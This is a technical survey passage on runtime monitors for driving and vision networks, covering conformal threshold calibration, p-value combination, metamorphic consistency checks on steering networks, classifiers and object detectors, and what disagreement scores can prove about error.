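Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. To keep the false alarm rate at or below δ with M calibration runs, they sort the runs' scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For M = 7 and δ = 1/8, this is position 7, the maximum. For M = 199 and δ = 1%, it is position 198, the second-highest score, so one extreme lap no longer sets the threshold. For M = 7 and δ = 1%, it is position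 8, which doesn't exist, so seven laps can't support a 1% guarantee at any threshold.

The calculation has to use whole laps. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 363 frames from one lap contain far less information than one frame from each of 363 laps. Agia and colleagues had the same problem with Sentinel, a monitor for robots that plan a few movements at a time. Sentinel measures how much each new plan differs from the overlapping part of the previous one and adds up the differences. This total never falls, so it crosses the threshold during a run if and only if the final total is above the threshold. The team could therefore calibrate on the final total from each run. For MarMot, the peak score from each lap can be used in the same way.

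The 1/8 is an average over all possible sets of seven laps, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. If the laps are independent as well as exchangeable, there is about a 13% chance (0.75⁷) that all seven peaks fall below the 75th percentile of normal peaks. More than a quarter of future normal laps would then exceed the highest of the seven.

Using several relations at once weakens the bound further. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest combining the horizontal flip, the contrast change and the noise. If any of the three can trigger the alarm, and each has a false alarm rate of up to 1/8, the combined rate could reach 3/8.

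### When the new lap isn't like the old ones

The LeoRover experiments already depart from the assumption of exchangeability. Their thresholds come from seven calibration laps on Circuit-1 but were also used on Circuit-2, which has broken lane lines and an extra line inside the track. A Circuit-2 lap isn't exchangeable with those seven, so the 1/8 doesn't apply to it, and the mirror relation raised a few false alarms there in normal driving. Fog breaks the assumption in the same way. As Agia and colleagues point out about their own monitor, calibrating on normal runs gives no guarantee about false alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the robot handles successfully.

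*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) notes that recorded runs depend on the controller as well as the environment. A retrained driving network therefore needs new calibration laps, even on the same road.

A threshold set on normal laps does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the bound on false alarms. Luo and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit missed dangers instead, in a system that warns drivers. They calibrate on dangerous situations and can limit the share of missed ones to ε with as few as 1/ε examples. For MarMot, a designer with 19 recorded failures could set the threshold just below the lowest of their peak scores. A new failure, if exchangeable with those 19, would then go undetected with a probability of at most 1/20. The drawback is more false alarms, because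 one failure with a very low peak could pull the threshold into the range of scores from normal laps.

Such a guarantee covers each situation separately, so missed warnings may still cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together. In two real driving datasets, they found that misses were not strongly correlated.

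More calibration data won't help if the exchangeability assumption fails. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), on monitors for models that keep adapting while in use, concludes that a remedy must either restore exchangeability or use evidence that remains valid when the data depend on one another. For a car, restoring exchangeability might mean setting separate thresholds for day and night, or for motorways and city streets, each calibrated on its own drives.

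### Thresholds that change along the route

Normal scores also vary within a lap, as the straight and the bend showed. A threshold that varies in the same way could be strict on straights without raising an alarm at every corner.

*ReAP* (2026) studies a failure monitor calibrated with successful runs and compares three ways of indexing such a threshold: by time since the start, by the fraction of the run completed, and by stage, with the run divided into a fixed number of stages that each have one threshold value. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a method whose guarantee covers the whole run. It averages the scores of successful runs at each time step and measures how far other successful runs stray from that average. It then draws a threshold curve that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross, again assuming that the runs are exchangeable.

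This approach suits the rover's circuit because the same bend comes at about the same point in every lap. On an open road, the car may be on a bend ten minutes into one trip and on a straight ten minutes into the next. A threshold that depends on how sharply the car is steering might work better there, but a faulty network's steering would then determine the threshold used to check it.

### Conformal p-values

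The rank argument behind the 1/8 belongs to a family of methods called conformal prediction. They usually express the result as a p-value, which measures how unusual a new score is among scores from normal operation. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula for n calibration scores:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1).

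Suppose the peaks of the seven normal laps are 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.30. A new lap with a peak of 0.26 has two calibration peaks above it, so p = 3/8. A peak of 0.32 has none above it, so p = 1/8. A monitor can update p while the car is driving, and p can only fall because the highest score so far can only rise.

The designer picks a tolerated false alarm rate, α, and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at or below α. If the new lap is normal and exchangeable with the others, the probability of an alarm is at most α. This bound holds for any disagreement score and doesn't require fitting a curve, but a poor score detects few failures. MarMot's rule, without the 10% margin, is the same as an alarm at α = 1/8.

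The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with seven calibration laps, a peak of 0.32 and a peak of 3.2 both get 1/8. Telling a slightly unusual lap from an extreme one takes more calibration laps. A p-value of 0.02 means that at most 2% of normal laps would look this unusual, not that the network has a 2% chance of working properly.

Calibrating on frames would supply thousands of scores and much finer p-values, but would also require thousands of tests. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that errors add up even when each test is sound by itself. Some procedures limit the share of alarms that are false, instead of the share of normal cases that raise an alarm. But they were designed for batches, and the versions for data that arrive one item at a time are more conservative because they can't use later evidence.

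### Combining several image changes

In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) combined conformal p-values with random image transformations. Their method starts from the equation that defines a metamorphic relation, which they call equivariance. A network learns to follow this relation on images like those it trained on but may not follow it on unfamiliar ones, so a violation suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

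For each new image, iDECODe picks several transformations at random and measures how far the network's outputs differ from the expected ones. It adds up these errors and compares the total with totals from normal calibration images to compute a p-value. The team proved that if the new image comes from the same source as the training data, the probability of wrongly flagging it is at most the chosen limit. The proof requires transformations to be drawn in the same way for calibration images and new ones. Using several transformations works better than using one because an unfamiliar image might, by chance, produce a normal error under any single transformation.

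The same step would help MarMot, which could add the scores from its relations for each frame, take the peak total for each lap, and calibrate one threshold on those peaks. The bound would then stay at 1/(n + 1) however many relations MarMot used, instead of growing with each one. The scores would first need a common scale, or the relation with the largest scores under normal conditions would dominate the sum.

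iDECODe's guarantee covers a single image, whereas a driving video is a long series of related ones. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, extended the approach to windows of 16 consecutive frames. Their transformations change the order of the frames: playing the clip at double speed, shuffling it, reversing all of it or only the second half, or leaving it alone. A separate network tries to guess which change it has been given, and its error is the score. This can reveal problems that no single frame shows, such as a skid or a camera stuck on one image. But since CODiT never runs the driving network, it can't detect an internal anomaly.

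CODiT repeats the test with n random transformations and merges the p-values using Fisher's method. It multiplies them to get t, and the combined value is

t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!), where L = −ln t.

Two p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056. Five combine to 0.011, which justifies an alarm at the 5% level even though none of the five would alone.

Fisher's method needs independent p-values. Windows from the same recording resemble each other, so the team used only one window from each calibration recording and drew a new set of windows for every p-value. In the CARLA driving simulator, they had 13 calibration recordings, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14, or 0.071. They combined 20 of these p-values. The AUC-ROC for telling altered conditions from clear daytime weather was 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for night and 0.967 for snow. These figures measure how well altered conditions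 were detected, and don't show whether the car would have driven badly in them.

The independence of the 20 p-values is still doubtful because they all describe the same window. A normal but unusual window could score high under every transformation, and Fisher's method would count that one oddity 20 times. In an experiment with five p-values on recordings of real cars, the average false alarm rate matched the chosen limit, which suggests that the problem was small in that case. The proof also covers only one window at a time. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to a whole drive would require a new calibration set for every window, which is impractical in real time.

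### Letting evidence build up

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that raising an alarm on single p-values makes a monitor oversensitive. They combined p-values in a running product called a martingale and tested two driving systems in CARLA, one for emergency braking and one for end-to-end driving. In a simple version of the martingale, each new p-value p multiplies the product by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625.

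Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the total from 1 to 125, while one p-value of 0.01 followed by three of 0.64 leaves it at about 1.2. The effect of an isolated oddity therefore fades, much as it does in MarMot's smoothing, but a lasting change soon produces a very large total. If the p-values are independent and normal, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 100, however long the car drives.

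Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. At ten frames a second, glare that lasts half a second gives five similar p-values, which the product includes as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos leave the "+1" out of the p-value formula, so a frame that scores higher than every calibration frame gets a p-value of 0, which then causes a division by zero.

Calibrating a metamorphic monitor on whole laps or trips is the safer choice. It gives one p-value per trip and requires no assumptions about how frames within a trip relate to one another, but it needs more calibration driving.

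### Networks with memory

MarMot's design assumes that the network's output depends only on the frame it is given. Some driving networks also use earlier frames. Stocco and Calzana describe Chauffeur, a Udacity network that predicts each steering angle from 100 consecutive images.

If a steering network keeps a memory across frames, running it on both the original and altered frames would put the altered frames into the memory it uses to steer. With the mirror relation, the road in its input would alternate between bending left and bending right twenty times a second. This could worsen its steering, in which case the monitor would cause the failures it was meant to predict.

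Ayerdi and colleagues propose keeping two saved states, one for the source frames and one for the altered frames. For each new frame, the monitor would load the source state, run the network on the source frame and save the updated state, then do the same with the other state and the altered frame. Each stream then has its own consistent history, and the flipped stream looks like a continuous drive along a mirrored road.

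Copying the source state just before each altered run would protect the steering but make the test unreliable. The copied state would reflect many ordinary frames, and the network would then receive a single flipped one, as if the road had jumped from one side to the other. Even a sound network might respond badly to that, so the disagreement would be weak evidence about its reliability on the source frame.

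Every relation needs its own state, so five relations require six states, including the one used for steering. When a relation's test is invalid, such as darkening at night, the monitor should keep feeding altered frames into that relation's state and ignore the score. A gap in the stream would make the first scores after it unreliable.

Memory can also make a disturbance last longer. If a network uses the last 100 images, one bad frame can affect its output for ten seconds at ten frames a second, far longer than the ten frames MarMot's filter covers. The filter and the threshold would both need new settings. The experiments with MarMot didn't cover this case, because neither the LeoRover's network nor DAVE-2 has a memory.

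## The same check on classifiers and object detectors

A steering network returns one number, so a monitor can compare its outputs on a source frame and an altered frame by subtraction. A classifier returns a probability for every possible label, and an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. A monitor can run the same check on these networks, but it needs other ways to measure how much the two outputs differ.

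### Comparing class probabilities

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. A monitor could simply check whether both images get the same label, but this misses large shifts in probability that leave the winner unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares all the probabilities:

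D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c)).

Here P(c) is the probability of class c on the source image, Q(c) is its probability on the altered image, and the sum runs over all classes. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a network classifies the state of a traffic light, and the monitor makes two altered copies of the picture:

| Image | Red | Yellow | Green | Divergence from source |
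|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Blurred copy | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Darkened copy | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.333 |

For the darkened copy, the three terms are 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.376, 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.061 and 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) = −0.104. They add up to a divergence of 0.333, about 45 times that of the blurred copy. The label is red every time, so comparing labels would not reveal a problem.

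The order of the two images matters because the formula weights each class by its probability under P. With the darkened copy as P and the source as Q, the divergence is 0.556. The monitor therefore has to use the same order during driving as the designer used to set the threshold.

Flipping an image is usually an invariance relation for a classifier, since a mirrored truck is still a truck. Arrows are an exception because a mirrored left-turn arrow points right, so the monitor would have to swap the probabilities of "left" and "right" before comparing.

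### A small network that predicts errors

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, trained a second network to judge from several altered copies whether a classifier's label was wrong. They used five image changes:

- a horizontal flip
- a horizontal blur of 3 pixels
- conversion to greyscale
- a contrast increase by a factor of 1.3
- gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to the power 0.85

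The classifier runs on the source image and all five copies. The method sorts the source image's logits from highest to lowest and puts the logits of every copy in that same class order. Sorting hides which classes are involved, so a second network can learn to predict errors from the pattern of scores, whatever the object is. The method keeps only the top 5 classes for STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), 10 for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 20 for ImageNet (a thousand classes). For STL-10, the six images therefore give 30 logits, which go into the second network. This small network has two hidden layers of 70 units and outputs the probability of an error. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained it on images that the classifier had not seen in training, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.

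A follow-up by Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, also tested the plain KL divergence between predictions on an image and its flipped copy. The table combines both papers' AUC-ROC values for telling wrong labels from right ones. The two baselines are the classifier's highest softmax probability, which needs no extra computation, and dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off.

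| Score | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.834 | not tested |
| KL divergence under a flip | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Small network, source image only | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| Small network, source and five copies | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The KL divergence barely improves on the softmax probability that the classifier already outputs. On classifiers given extra training against attacks, it did slightly worse, with 0.801 compared to 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 compared to 0.842 on CIFAR-100.

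The small network does better. On STL-10, most of the gain comes from the altered copies. On ImageNet, most of it requires no extra runs of the classifier, because the AUC-ROC rises by 0.024 when the small network uses only the top 20 logits of the source image, and by another 0.009 when the five copies are added.

The copies helped more with objects that the classifier had no label for, which a car will also meet. In ten experiments, Bahat and Shakhnarovich withheld two of the ten STL-10 classes from training, then tested how well the small network flagged images of them along with ordinary mistakes. Adding the copies to the source image raised the average AUC-ROC from 0.716 to 0.762.

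The choice of image change also mattered. In the 2018 experiments on STL-10, the KL divergence reached 0.809 with a flip but only 0.708 with greyscale. Colour helps identify objects, so removing it may disturb correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

### How much the softmax probability already reveals

In a much larger comparison, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found less favourable results. They altered each image in six mild ways: a 2° rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of copies that keep the original label with the average change in the highest probability. Across 201 evaluations on everyday photographs and retinal scans, the score was worse on average than the softmax probability at finding mistakes on clean images, for every family of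 network. Its average AUC-ROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for the softmax probability, across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. For 14 networks trained from scratch on small photographs, the averages were 0.904 and 0.920. The KL divergence didn't beat the softmax probability on those 14 networks either.

Kalita and Singh explain this with the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. They prove that an image change can alter the label only if

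margin ≤ √2 × the length of the change in the logits.

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2, so the logits must move by at least 1.41 before the label can change. The smallest such move lowers the top logit by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, which brings both to 4. Whether the label changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The run on the source image already gives the margin, so the altered copies add information only if, at the same margin, the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no difference. The distance moved separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.515.

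When Kalita and Singh used the extra runs to average the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies, instead of measuring how much they differed, the AUC-ROC for the 14 networks rose from 0.920 to 0.939.

These results weaken the case for the metamorphic check on classifiers more than for the steering version. DAVE-2 outputs a steering command with no probability attached, so the disagreement score doesn't duplicate a confidence score that the model already provides.

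The same inequality could also identify images for which a monitor can skip the altered copies. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits moved on a calibration set and certified any new image whose margin was too large for such a movement to overturn. With the permitted failure rate at 5%, they certified 23% of images on average, and the label of a certified image changed in only 0.02% of all cases. The certified share varied widely, from 1% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 64% for transformers on STL-10. As with the steering threshold, the guarantee requires new images to be exchangeable with the calibration set.

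### Noise and deliberate attacks

Altered copies do add information when something has inflated the classifier's confidence. On images with artificial noise, Kalita and Singh's score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur alone reached an AUC-ROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin, probably because blurring removes some of the noise and so changes labels that depended on it. On images that were already blurred, their full score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. A monitor would therefore have to identify what was wrong with an image before selecting which score to use. A combined score trained on other kinds of damage didn't solve this, since it gained only 0.002 on noise.

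An adversarial attack makes small, deliberate changes to an image so that a network mislabels it. Bahat and colleagues detected such attacks far better than natural mistakes. When they used the KL divergence between a network's predictions on the original and flipped images, the AUC-ROC on ImageNet was 0.966 for attacks and 0.823 for natural mistakes. Both figures count an answer as correct if the true label was among the top five. A high score against attacks is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will catch a classifier's natural mistakes.

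The attackers in that test did not know about the check. Bahat and colleagues then tested attackers with full knowledge of it. These attackers targeted the classifier and the check as one system with an extra "adversarial" class, which the system outputs whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold set for 1% false alarms. The flip check failed on every image, compared with 2% of images before. The average distortion rose from 0.75 to 1.64, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but remained invisible to people.

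They recovered some protection by dividing the logits by 0.12 before applying softmax. This concentrates the probability on the top few classes, so the attacker has to keep those classes stable under the flip. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong label then got past the check on 53% of images, with a plainly visible average distortion of 7.54. But attackers who would accept any wrong label needed a distortion of only 1.4.

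Kalita and Singh found a similar trade-off. When the attacker also tried to keep the label stable under the six image changes, the AUC-ROC for detecting the attack fell from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the label fell from 98% to 6%. Kalita and Singh tried only one such strategy, and a better one might avoid the trade-off.

### Training on flipped images

A network trained on flipped images might have learned to give the same output for an image and its flip, even when that output is wrong, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. Bahat and colleagues tested this with two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one with flips and the other without, and found no meaningful difference in how well the check rejected errors. Flipping also exposed errors in their ImageNet classifier, which had been trained with flips.

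They explain that ordinary training rewards the right label on each version of a picture separately and never compares the two outputs. A network can therefore learn that left-facing and right-facing trucks are both trucks without learning to treat a picture and its mirror image alike. When it gets a new picture wrong, nothing in its training forces it to make the same mistake on the flipped copy.

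This is encouraging for monitors that alter images in ways also common in training, such as flips and brightness changes. But the direct comparison involved only two classifiers on one dataset, and the paper gives no figures for it. It also doesn't cover training that penalises disagreement between versions of an image, which could weaken the signal much more.

### Matching boxes

An object detector's predictions on the original and altered frames can differ in more ways than a classifier's. A box may disappear, appear, move, change size or get a new label. Before comparing the two lists of boxes, the monitor has to put them in the same coordinates. Darkening or blurring doesn't move any objects, so those boxes need no correction. After a horizontal flip, a box that runs from column x₁ to column x₂ in an image w pixels wide maps back to columns w − x₂ and w − x₁. *Rethinking Uncertainty in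 Segmentation* (2026) applies the same step to networks that label every pixel. It maps the outputs for six flipped and rotated versions back to the original position and uses the variance at each pixel as the uncertainty.

The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car's box spans columns 100 to 300 of an image 1,000 pixels wide, and the detector puts it at columns 720 to 920 in the flipped copy. Flipped back, that second box spans columns 80 to 280. If the top and bottom edges agree, the boxes share 180 columns and together cover 220, so the IoU is 0.82.

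When an image contains several objects, the monitor must also match the boxes from one version to the boxes from the other. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) discards any pair with an IoU of 0.5 or less, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing, to maximise the total overlap. The score for two versions of an image is the average IoU of the matched pairs.

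In the formula as printed, a box without a partner has no effect on the score as long as some other pair matches. For example, a source frame might show a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian. In one altered copy, all three boxes have partners, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. In another, the pedestrian's box has vanished and a new box has appeared on a shadow, but the car and cyclist have the same IoUs as before. The average IoU drops only from 0.80 to 0.75. A changed label has no effect either, because the score uses only the boxes' positions. When the detector finds nothing in either version, the score is zero, so an empty road gets the same score as the worst possible disagreement.

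Manoharan and colleagues designed the score for comparing detectors, where these gaps matter less than they would in an alarm. The optimal correction cost, one of the measures they use to grade detectors against human labels, is a better basis for an alarm. In their version, a matched pair adds 1 − IoU to the total, and each box without a partner adds 0.6. A monitor using this measure would get 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 for the first altered copy and 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7 for the second, nearly three times as much.

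The check needs to tolerate small differences. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), on vehicles that share sensor data, warns that requiring identical boxes produces many false positives, because boxes drift slightly. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in a detection's position and confidence into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. Tolerance is harder to apply when boxes appear or disappear. If a detector reports only objects above 50% confidence, a drop from 51% to 49% removes a whole box, even though the network's raw output has hardly changed.

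### Adding objects and changing traffic lights

Some metamorphic relations for detectors change what is in the scene. MetaOD, the tool that Wang and Su (2019) describe in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, pastes an extra object into a photograph. The new object doesn't cover any of the others, so the detector should still find everything it found before. MetaOD compares the detector's results on the two images but leaves out the pasted object, because it might be hard to recognise if pasted awkwardly.

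For object detectors, the check treats the boxes from the original image as correct and requires the boxes from the altered image to reach a mean average precision of 100%. This standard measure combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds. Small shifts in a box's position don't lower the score, but a missing box does. An extra box may not, because the usual calculation ranks boxes by confidence, and a false box ranked last in its class leaves the score at 100%.

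MetaOD cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 photographs, kept the largest tenth and pasted them into 500 other photographs. It chose objects that resembled those already in the picture and placed them nearby. In a trial with 14,850 images, placing them near an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. In the full test of eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 38,345 of 292,206 images (13.1%) caused errors. In one street scene, adding a vehicle made a detector miss a cyclist and several cars it had previously detected. Because MetaOD looks for positions that cause errors, the 13.1% reflects how easily someone can provoke them, not how often they occur on ordinary images.

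Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, built a test for traffic-light detectors with two kinds of relation. Seven image changes imitate weather and camera faults, such as rain, fog, overexposure and motion blur, and should leave the output unchanged. Five others alter the lights themselves, and the output should change to match:

| Change to the traffic light | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Swap red and green | Same box, opposite state; yellow stays yellow |
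| Move sideways by its own width | Box moves by the same distance |
| Add a copy | One more box |
| Rotate by 90° | Box with width and height exchanged |
| Shrink the scene | Smaller box |

To swap a traffic light's colours, TigAug recolours the light and turns it upside down, so that red stays on top. A "stop left" arrow becomes "go left". This relation can expose a fault that the weather changes miss. A detector that labels every light green will give the same label in rain and fog, but it fails the check when a green light is changed to red. The mirror relation can likewise expose a network that always steers right.

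Lu and colleagues tested four detectors on two sets of road images. Mean average precision fell by an average of 39.8% when the images were altered, with the largest drops for rotation (63.9%) and motion blur (63.5%) and the smallest for shrinking (17.1%). Some of the altered images were poor tests. Two graduate students inspected those from one dataset and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. A third student settled disagreements in the trial rounds. The motion blur also smears each pixel along a line about 15 pixels long, which could make a distant light unrecognisable.

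MetaOD and TigAug are both offline tests. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy against human labels, which they adjusted for each change to the image, but no such labels exist on the road. TigAug took 0.88 seconds on average to make an image, and up to 3.03 seconds to swap colours. A live version would also have to find the traffic lights before it could recolour them. If it relied on the detector's own boxes, it couldn't test a light that the detector had missed.

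### Live checks on driving detectors

Checking altered frames could be more useful for detectors than for classifiers, because a missed object may leave no confidence score to read. *TRIM* (2026), which concerns monitors for driving detectors, raises this problem for methods that rely on low confidence, since a missed object may not produce even a candidate box. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the darkened frame but not in the source frame, the monitor can give a warning that it could not give from the source output alone. The check cannot catch consistent errors, such as missing the pedestrian in both frames.

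Manoharan and colleagues come closest to testing this on driving images. They made nine copies of each image with mild changes in brightness, contrast, blur, noise, sharpness and colour, and compared the detected boxes for every pair of copies. They then ran two detectors on 1,000 street images from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, and checked whether the more consistent detector on each image was also the more accurate one.

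For the main pair of detectors, the more consistent one was also the more accurate in 124 of 130 images (95%). The other 870 images were excluded because the two detectors were too close in accuracy, consistency or both. For a weak and a strong version of the same detector, the result held in 159 of 217 images (73%). Simpler signals did little better than guessing on the main pair. Average confidence identified the better detector in 55% of the images where it could separate the two, and average overlap without one-to-one matching did so in 56%. The matching step therefore seems to matter a great deal.

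Choosing the better of two detectors is easier than deciding whether one detector is safe to rely on at a given moment. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, because an image's unfamiliarity doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. Manoharan and colleagues did not measure how many missed cars or pedestrians an alarm would catch, or how often it would go off when the detector was right. Running the nine copies one after another took about 265 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, eight times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second.

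Changing the whole image may also miss problems with individual objects, such as a pedestrian who blends into the background. For this reason, *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes altering individual objects instead. A live monitor that did this would face the same difficulty as a live TigAug, because it could alter only objects that have already been detected.

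## What agreement and disagreement can prove

A metamorphic monitor's disagreement score puts a minimum on the steering error but doesn't measure it, because the monitor has no correct steering angle to compare against. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general principle that if a system's answers break a rule that correct answers must follow, at least one answer is wrong, but the rule can't be used to tell which.

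### How much error a score implies

Let y be the correct steering for the source frame, a the network's output on that frame, and b its output on the altered frame. If the relation is valid, the correct steering for the altered frame is g(y), where g either leaves a number unchanged or reverses its sign. Applying g to two numbers doesn't change the distance between them, so the error on the source frame, |a − y|, equals |g(a) − g(y)|.

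The triangle inequality says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third point. Going from g(a) to b by way of g(y) gives

u = |g(a) − b| ≤ |g(a) − g(y)| + |g(y) − b| = |a − y| + |g(y) − b|.

The score u is therefore at most the sum of the errors on the two frames, so at least one output must be wrong by u/2 or more.

In the earlier example, the network outputs +0.20 on the source frame and +0.05 on its flipped copy, which gives a score of 0.25. At least one output is therefore off by 0.125 or more. Many values of the correct steering fit these outputs, including the following four:

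| Correct steering, source frame | Error on source frame | Error on flipped frame |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| +0.075 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Only the source output moves the car, and its error could be zero or much larger than the score.

The bound is most useful when the relation holds exactly, as in chess. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change its value. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions, and in 0.09% of them, or about 180, the engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In each of those cases, at least one rating must have been off by more than 0.25, whatever the true value was.

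For a road image, a range of steering angles is usually acceptable. If anything from +0.15 to +0.25 would do, a network that outputs +0.16 on one frame and +0.24 on a darkened copy is right both times but still scores 0.08. Before halving the score, the designer has to subtract the width of the acceptable range and any change in the correct steering caused by altering the image. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a steering network always makes some error, so calling its output wrong requires a threshold. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* recommends that experts in the application choose such thresholds and make them stricter where safety is at stake.

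An alarm from MarMot proves less than a single raw score does because MarMot smooths the scores. With the earlier example's threshold of 0.33 and smoothing weights that sum to 2.93, an alarm shows that at least one of the last ten raw scores was above 0.113. If the relation holds exactly, at least one of the 20 outputs behind those scores was off by more than 0.056 on a scale from −1 to +1. A car could easily make errors of that size while driving safely, so the evidence for trusting the alarm has to come from experiments.

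If a classifier's labels for the original and altered frames should match but don't, at least one is wrong. The halving rule doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### Errors that cancel out

A score of zero means that the two errors are the same size, but that size could be anything. Let e₁ be the output minus the correct value on the source frame, and e₂ the same difference on the altered frame. The score is |e₁ − e₂| under an invariance relation, so identical errors cancel, and |e₁ + e₂| under the mirror relation, so errors of equal size and opposite sign cancel.

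Four toy networks show the effect on a bend where the correct steering is +0.30:

| Network | Source output | Source error | Score when darkened | Score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs +0.1 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Steers half as much as it should | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct in normal light, steers half as much in dim light | +0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

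A network that always outputs a steering value of 0 satisfies every relation, but it would drive off the road at the first bend. If the correct value there is 0.30, the network's error is −0.30 on the original frame and +0.30 on the mirrored one. The mirror relation only checks that the two outputs sum to zero, so these errors cancel and the monitor doesn't detect them.

Like the earlier network stuck at 5° to the right, the network that always outputs +0.1 passes all four invariance relations and fails only the mirror relation, with a score of 0.2. On a straight road, its outputs for the original and mirrored frames are both wrong by exactly 0.1, half the score, so no general bound can guarantee an error larger than half the score.

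By contrast, darkening the image exposes the fault in the network that steers badly in dim light, but flipping the image doesn't. This is a reason to combine relations. But none of MarMot's five relations would catch the network that always outputs 0 or the one that steers half as much as it should. Shifting the image sideways could expose both, because the correct steering changes with the car's apparent position in the lane, and these networks would respond too little or not at all. However, such a shift requires an extra correction to the expected angle.

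Real networks can make the same error on both frames in less obvious ways. Suppose a network mistakes a tar seam for the lane line. The seam is still visible after darkening or blurring, and in a flipped image the network follows it on the other side. Every score stays low while the car follows the wrong line. Because the same network processes both images, an error on one will often appear on the other.

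Some relations expose many more faults than others. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gimitest* that many relations rarely reveal faults because they check something trivial or tolerate too large a difference. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tried 36 relations on three language models. The share of tests that broke a relation ranged from 0% to 80% and averaged 18%. Some of that spread comes from poor tests, since many of the violations they checked by hand were not real faults.

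Passing one relation is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events and checked that its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1. When they told the model to consider both questions together, large violations fell from 19 to 5 out of 175 pairs. Large differences between its forecasts for rephrased versions of the same question rose from 13 to 18 out of 104. That rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the improvement carried over to rephrased questions.

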